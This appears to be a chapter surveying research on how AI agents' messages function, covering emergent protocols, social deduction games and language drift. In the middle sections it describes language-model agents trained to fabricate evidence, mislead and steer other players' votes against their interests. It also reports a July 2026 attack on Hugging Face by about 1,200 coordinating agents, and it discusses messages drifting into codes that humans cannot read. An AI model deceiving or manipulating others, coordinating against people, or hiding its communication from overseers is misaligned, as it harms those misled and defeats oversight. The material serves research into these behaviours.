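The translations in the driving game preserved only part of the meaning. In one test, a model of a human listener guessed from a message which of two situations the speaker had been in. It was right 57% of the time with translated messages from the agents, 50% with random translations and 77% with messages from people. When the agents drove alongside replayed human games, the reward was 1.54 with translation by belief and 1.35 with random translation, compared with 1.93 for two agents that shared a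 language.

This criterion can't separate reports from commands in the parcel game. When the parcel is to the north and B faces east, A would send "north" under one protocol and "left" under the other, and B would conclude from either message that the parcel is to the north. The formula averages only over situations that fit both messages, so q is zero and "left" counts as a perfect translation of "north". So does "right", which fits when B faces west. This follows from the published formula, though the paper doesn't discuss such a case. Both translations would fail a stricter criterion that checked every situation where A sends the original message, because each gives B the wrong belief in half of those situations.

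### Playing with strangers

Cross-play pairs a sender from one training run with a receiver from another. Success usually drops, and for Chauhan and Bera's agents it fell from 0.980 to 0.144. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) attributes such drops to symbols being nearly interchangeable, which allows many equally good codes that outsiders can't understand.

A low score doesn't show that two pairs use messages for different purposes. In the parcel game, a sender that reports and a receiver that obeys commands succeed 50% of the time, because their codes match for only one of the two headings. A sender and receiver that both use reports, but with the symbols reversed, never succeed, so the worst possible score arises only between codes with the same function.

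Renaming the symbols helps separate these cases. Swapping the two symbols raises success from 0% to 100% for the reversed reports but leaves the report–command pair at 50%, because that pair needs a translation that changes with B's heading. Neither kind of translation helped Chauhan and Bera's agents much.

High scores between agents from separate training runs are also ambiguous. The runs may have settled on the same commands or the same reports, the task may not need messages, or the agents may be able to agree on a code after they meet. Cope and Schoots trained agents to do this in a game where a teacher and a student first see the same series of numbers, while the teacher sends a symbol with each. The teacher then sees a number that is hidden from the student and has to identify it with a symbol. In some training runs, the channel reassigned the symbols at random in every episode, so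 no fixed code could work. This improved the agents' performance with strangers, but success in such a case doesn't show that the agents already shared a code, because they can establish one during the episode.

Cross-play therefore measures compatibility. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) points out that most studies don't investigate whether agents interpret symbols the same way, as long as they coordinate successfully. To test function, the experimenter can use a script with a known rule as the stranger. In the parcel game, four scripts are enough: one that obeys the symbol, one that combines it with the heading, and a reversed version of each. A perfectly trained sender will succeed every time with exactly one of them, and that script's rule shows whether the sender was giving commands or reports.

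## Do messages between language-model agents do what their words say?

A language model is a network trained on large amounts of human text to predict what comes next. Two agents built from such models don't have to invent a code, because each can already respond sensibly to messages like "the door is blocked" or "wait here". A sender is therefore much less likely to face the problem that stalled RIAL, where a useful message earned no reward because no receiver understood it. But the messages may not do what their familiar words suggest.

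Suppose robots A and B use English. A has learned to say "The doorway is clear" whenever B should drive through, even when B has to push a light crate aside, and B drives through every time. The sentence has the form of a report but works as a command. An order can also work as a report. If A says "Come here" only when there is a parcel at its end of the hall, B might mark the parcel on its map and carry on with its own delivery. Grammatical mood (whether a sentence is a statement, an order or a question) gives us a first guess about function, which we still have to test.

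Words also make it easier to say when a message is false. An invented symbol means only what the agents use it for, but "The doorway is clear" is false in ordinary English when a crate is blocking the doorway, even if B knows how A uses the sentence. A false message can therefore still help its receiver.

### Crewmates and an impostor

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train both agents' messages and their actions. In Cicero, a 2022 system for the negotiation game Diplomacy, one part learned to choose moves by reinforcement learning, and a separate part wrote the dialogue. The planned moves were passed to the dialogue part as an "intent", so the reward for good moves didn't directly shape the messages.

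Sarkar and colleagues' agents played a simplified version of Among Us. Four crewmates try to finish tasks in a grid of rooms while one impostor tries to kill them. Players see only what happens in their own room. When someone reports a body, each player speaks twice, using at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) each time, and then they vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the impostor or finish the tasks.

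A reward for winning does little to show which messages helped, so Sarkar and colleagues added two terms to the training objective. Before the discussion and after each message, the game prompts every living crewmate to say whom it would vote for. Let π(q | τ) be the probability that a crewmate votes for the true impostor, given everything it has seen and heard.

- The *listening loss* is −log π(q | τ), which falls as the crewmate becomes more likely to vote correctly.
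- The *speaking reward* is the change in B after a message, where B is the sum of π(q | τ) over all living crewmates.

For example, if three crewmates' probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 before a message and 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 after it, B rises from 1.2 to 1.7 and the speaker receives a reward of 0.5. This reward resembles the influence rewards that Jaques and colleagues proposed, but it is positive only when votes move towards the right answer.

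Untrained models, including one more than four times the size of the model used for training, won less than 20% of games. Agents trained only on the game's own rewards did better, and adding the listening loss improved results again. With both the listening loss and the speaking reward, crewmates won twice as often as those trained on the game's rewards alone, though the speaking reward contributed relatively little of this gain. When impostors also trained against them over several rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

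We can't attribute the whole improvement to conversation, because the listening loss also teaches crewmates to draw conclusions from what they saw before anyone spoke, such as a murder. None of the baselines trained the same crewmates without discussion, so the results don't show how much the discussion contributed.

### Useful lies

The trained crewmates often named the impostor, and naming a player generally made others more likely to vote against that player. They also offered evidence, for example that Green was leaving the room where the body was, but some of it was made up.

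The speaking reward explains why false evidence could persist through training. A crewmate that invents a sighting of the real impostor earns the same reward as one that reports a true sighting, if both messages shift the votes equally. All the crewmates gain when they eject the impostor, so these lies aren't manipulation in the sense of gaining at the receiver's expense.

The impostor's lies are different because Sarkar and colleagues reversed the sign of its speaking reward, so it earned more when crewmates became less likely to vote for it. Impostors answered accusations by accusing others, and they copied the way crewmates talked. Crewmates that hadn't seen the murder tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes helped the impostor.

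Votes can't show whether "Green is the impostor" is a report or a command to vote for Green because, as in Lewis's game, there is one right act for each fact. The "beliefs" in the speaking reward don't help, since they are also probabilities of voting for someone. A better test would be to tell a crewmate that Green left a certain room, then ask where Green had been. A crewmate that took the sentence as a report should be able to answer, while one that merely became more likely to vote for Green might not.

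Another part of the training may also have shaped the evidence-like sentences. To preserve the models' language skills, Sarkar and colleagues trained them to predict their next observation, and found that this helped their speech match the game's descriptions of events. A model might therefore say that Green left a room partly because it had learned to write such descriptions, whatever effect the sentence had on listeners.

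In some earlier runs, in which all the crewmates learned together, they stopped talking. Only the impostor spoke, so the crewmates voted it out and won almost every game at first. Like the secret handshake in the stag hunt, silence showed who belonged to the group. An impostor that knew the convention could have copied it. Sarkar and colleagues prevented the convention from forming by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so that it didn't learn with the others.

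### Rewarding influence or evidence

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, measured the influence of single messages more directly. They used Avalon, a game in which players with hidden loyalties vote on which team to send on a mission. The other players voted once without the trained agent's message and once after reading it. The researchers rewarded the agent for moving votes in a chosen direction, and also when the second vote went that way. Over training, the vote went in the chosen direction more often with all five models tested, with gains of 10.6% to 21.3%. Players voted twice throughout training, so the chance to reconsider doesn't by itself explain the increase.

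A second task trained one player to protect a hidden werewolf by directing votes at someone else. Training increased success at this by 2.1% to 28.7%, depending on the model. With the model that improved most, the werewolf's side won 48.0% more often. This is good evidence that language models can learn to steer others against their own interests. But the other players were fixed pretrained models, so, like the team members in the first stage of Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment, they couldn't learn to discount the misleading messages.

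Zhang and colleagues also trained all the players on one side together, rewarding them for identifying hidden roles and coordinating votes. In six-player Werewolf, the side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. This doesn't show that they learned to argue well, since Sarkar and colleagues' silent crewmates were also nearly unbeatable. Pairing players from different training runs would help show whether they relied on a private convention. The results are preliminary, as the preprint describes one curve from another experiment as a placeholder.

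Messages can read like ordinary language even when they have little effect. In the game Avalon, the Assassin can win at the end by identifying a particular opponent. When the reward depended only on winning, the Assassin improved more clearly than the other roles tested, and its messages became shorter over training, often just a few words of agreement. Saying "I agree" may have helped it avoid attention, or may have had no effect.

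Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, rewarded evidence instead of influence. Each team had to choose the best of four options from a table of ratings, but each agent saw only part of the table. A program calculated the probability P(y* | Kᵢ) that agent i should give to the best option y*, based on the information Kᵢ it had. The value of a message was the reduction in

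Φ = −Σᵢ log₂ P(y* | Kᵢ).

For example, a rating that raises this probability from ¼ to ½ for two teammates is worth two bits. The sender earned a positive reward only if the rating was correct and the sender had seen or received evidence for it. Agents were penalized for inventing ratings. An agent that requested a missing rating earned a reward based on how much a truthful answer would help.

The fabricated sightings in Among Us would therefore earn nothing under this scheme. But the program calculates a message's effect on an ideal reader rather than on the actual teammates, and it assigns a value to a request before any answer arrives. So training could maintain reports and requests that nobody acted on, much as an autoencoder can learn descriptions that nobody reads. To address this, the researchers separately rewarded agents for using the information they received.

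The study tested three models on seven new tasks, each scored out of 100. The total score rose by 24.7 to 31.9 points with the information rewards, compared with 1.7 to 11.1 points when agents learned only from the team's final result. One model disclosed 74.3% of its private facts in a group decision task, up from 68.5% before training. Across three of the tasks, the share of conversations in which agents ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%. These changes are modest, and the figures come from classifying conversations, not from replacing messages to see what they caused.

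A truthful report can also be useless. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) describes two agents that each know one connector type and must decide whether the two match. Each can truthfully report a 50% chance of a match, but those reports don't help them decide. They have to share the connector types themselves, just as agent 2 in the two-bit game needed agent 1's bit.

### When ordinary words drift

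Training can change the words as well as their use. Sarkar and colleagues penalised agents for moving too far from the original language model. When the penalty was too weak, the agents produced random tokens and stopped improving, so they had not developed a new language. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes earlier work by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents that started with human language drifted away from it under a task reward and could still use their messages.

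Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, explain how language can drift in a single model that writes out its reasoning before answering. If the reward depends only on the answer, any reasoning that leads to the right answer receives the same reward. They prove that such training allows unlimited drift from human language, whereas training on a fixed set of example texts limits it. Messages between agents can drift in a similar way if sender and receiver change together, but a receiver that still reads the words in the old way would limit the drift.

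Sullivan and Koller also prove a theorem that limiting drift limits the highest reward a model can reach. The theorem doesn't show that capable agents must become unreadable, because its measure of drift covers both the reasoning and the final answer. A model that maximises reward puts all its probability on the most likely answer, while the human distribution gives some to other answers, and this difference alone makes the measured drift infinite. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all the drift can come from the answers. They still count it as language drift, arguing that if the same reasoning leads to a different answer, its interpretation has changed.

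The form of messages can change greatly while their functions stay the same. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language models treated a fictional alien. One model, the observer, could see the symptoms and apply treatments, while the other, the specialist, had the instructions for choosing a treatment. The pairs kept to English when they had 2,000 characters per round, but they developed codes that people couldn't understand when they had only 150 and could agree on conventions between rounds. The perplexity of their text, which measures how poorly a model of English predicts it, became about five times as high on average.

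The link between symptoms and treatments changed every round, so the observer could describe a symptom the same way each time, but the specialist might have to give a different instruction. The observer's messages were therefore reports and the specialist's were commands, both in English and in code. This division came from the roles the researchers assigned. The agents also learned by reading their earlier exchanges, not by reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show which functions a reward would have produced.

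One way to detect drift is to show several agents the same events and check whether they apply a word the same way. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes certifying only words on which agents rarely disagree, and reports that this reduced disagreement between fine-tuned language models by 51%. But agents that agree on when a word applies may still respond to it differently. For example, two agents could always agree on which doorways are "blocked" while one of them treats the word as an order to stop.

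A much larger set of messages comes from the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, including questions, requests, shared information, task assignments and coordination signals such as HOLD and STOP. Because this was an observed event rather than a controlled test of learned protocols, it shows that agents used messages in these ways but not which uses training had selected for.

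### Messages without words

Language models can also send each other the numbers they compute internally. *Beyond tokens* (2026) compares three kinds of these messages: embeddings, which represent tokens as lists of numbers; hidden states, which come from partway through the model's computation; and key–value caches, which store what the model needs to refer back to earlier text. Hidden states include more of the sender's intermediate work than embeddings do, but the receiver needs a network similar to the sender's to read them.

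Messages sent as hidden states have no grammatical mood from which to make even a first guess about their function. A hidden state might contain both what the sender has read and what it is about to conclude, and the receiver could use either. Lazaridou and Baroni's objection to continuous channels seems especially relevant because the receiver gets direct access to part of the sender's internal state.

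*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* shows that simply comparing scores with and without messages can be misleading. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a small model scored 15.00 percentage points higher with messages than without them. It still scored 8.33 points higher when the messages came from different problems, so only the remaining 6.67 points depended on the message being about the right problem.

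On easier arithmetic problems, messages lowered the same model's score by only 1.00 point, but this was the net result of two larger effects. Messages from other problems lowered the score by 6.17 points, and the right content recovered 5.17. The receiver did about as well with a message it had generated for itself, so even useful content didn't show that a second agent was needed. These figures come from 60 to 100 problems and vary between models. The channel also hadn't been trained with reinforcement learning, so the figures are more useful as a demonstration of the test than as evidence about learned protocols.

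### Testing sentences

Message substitution still works when the messages are sentences, but the replacement has to make sense in the conversation. A sentence from another game might mention a player who is already dead. This is a particular problem in a game about finding an impostor, because an odd remark can make listeners suspect the speaker and change their votes even if they don't believe the remark. A better replacement would come from the same speaker in a similar situation, with the same players alive and the same rooms in play.

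Sentences can be paraphrased, which allows a test that isn't possible with single symbols. If a receiver responds to "Green left the room" but not to "Green walked out", it may have learned a private use for the first sentence. But a paraphrase can also change the tone, how certain the speaker sounds, or what the sentence implies. Changing "Green left" to "Green fled", for example, suggests guilt. An experimenter therefore needs several paraphrases, and should check how the model responds to them before it is trained as a receiver. If the model treats two versions alike before training but not afterward, training has probably made the exact wording matter.

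The false-context test can also be used with language-model agents. If robots receive their observations as text, an experimenter can change "B is facing east" to "B is facing west" in A's input and leave B's input unchanged. The earlier conversation must be consistent with the edit, or A may respond to the contradiction. The reverse test, which changes B's heading instead, can reveal a command worded as a report. If "The parcel is to the north" worked as a command to turn, B would make the same turn whichever way it was facing.

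When both agents receive the same replacement message, as in the test for a shared coin, the experimenter also has to remove or replace any private plan the sender has written about it. Suppose A writes privately that it will let B go first, then says "You go first". If the experimenter changes only the message, to "I'll go first", A may still follow its written plan, even if it would otherwise have treated the message as a coin toss.
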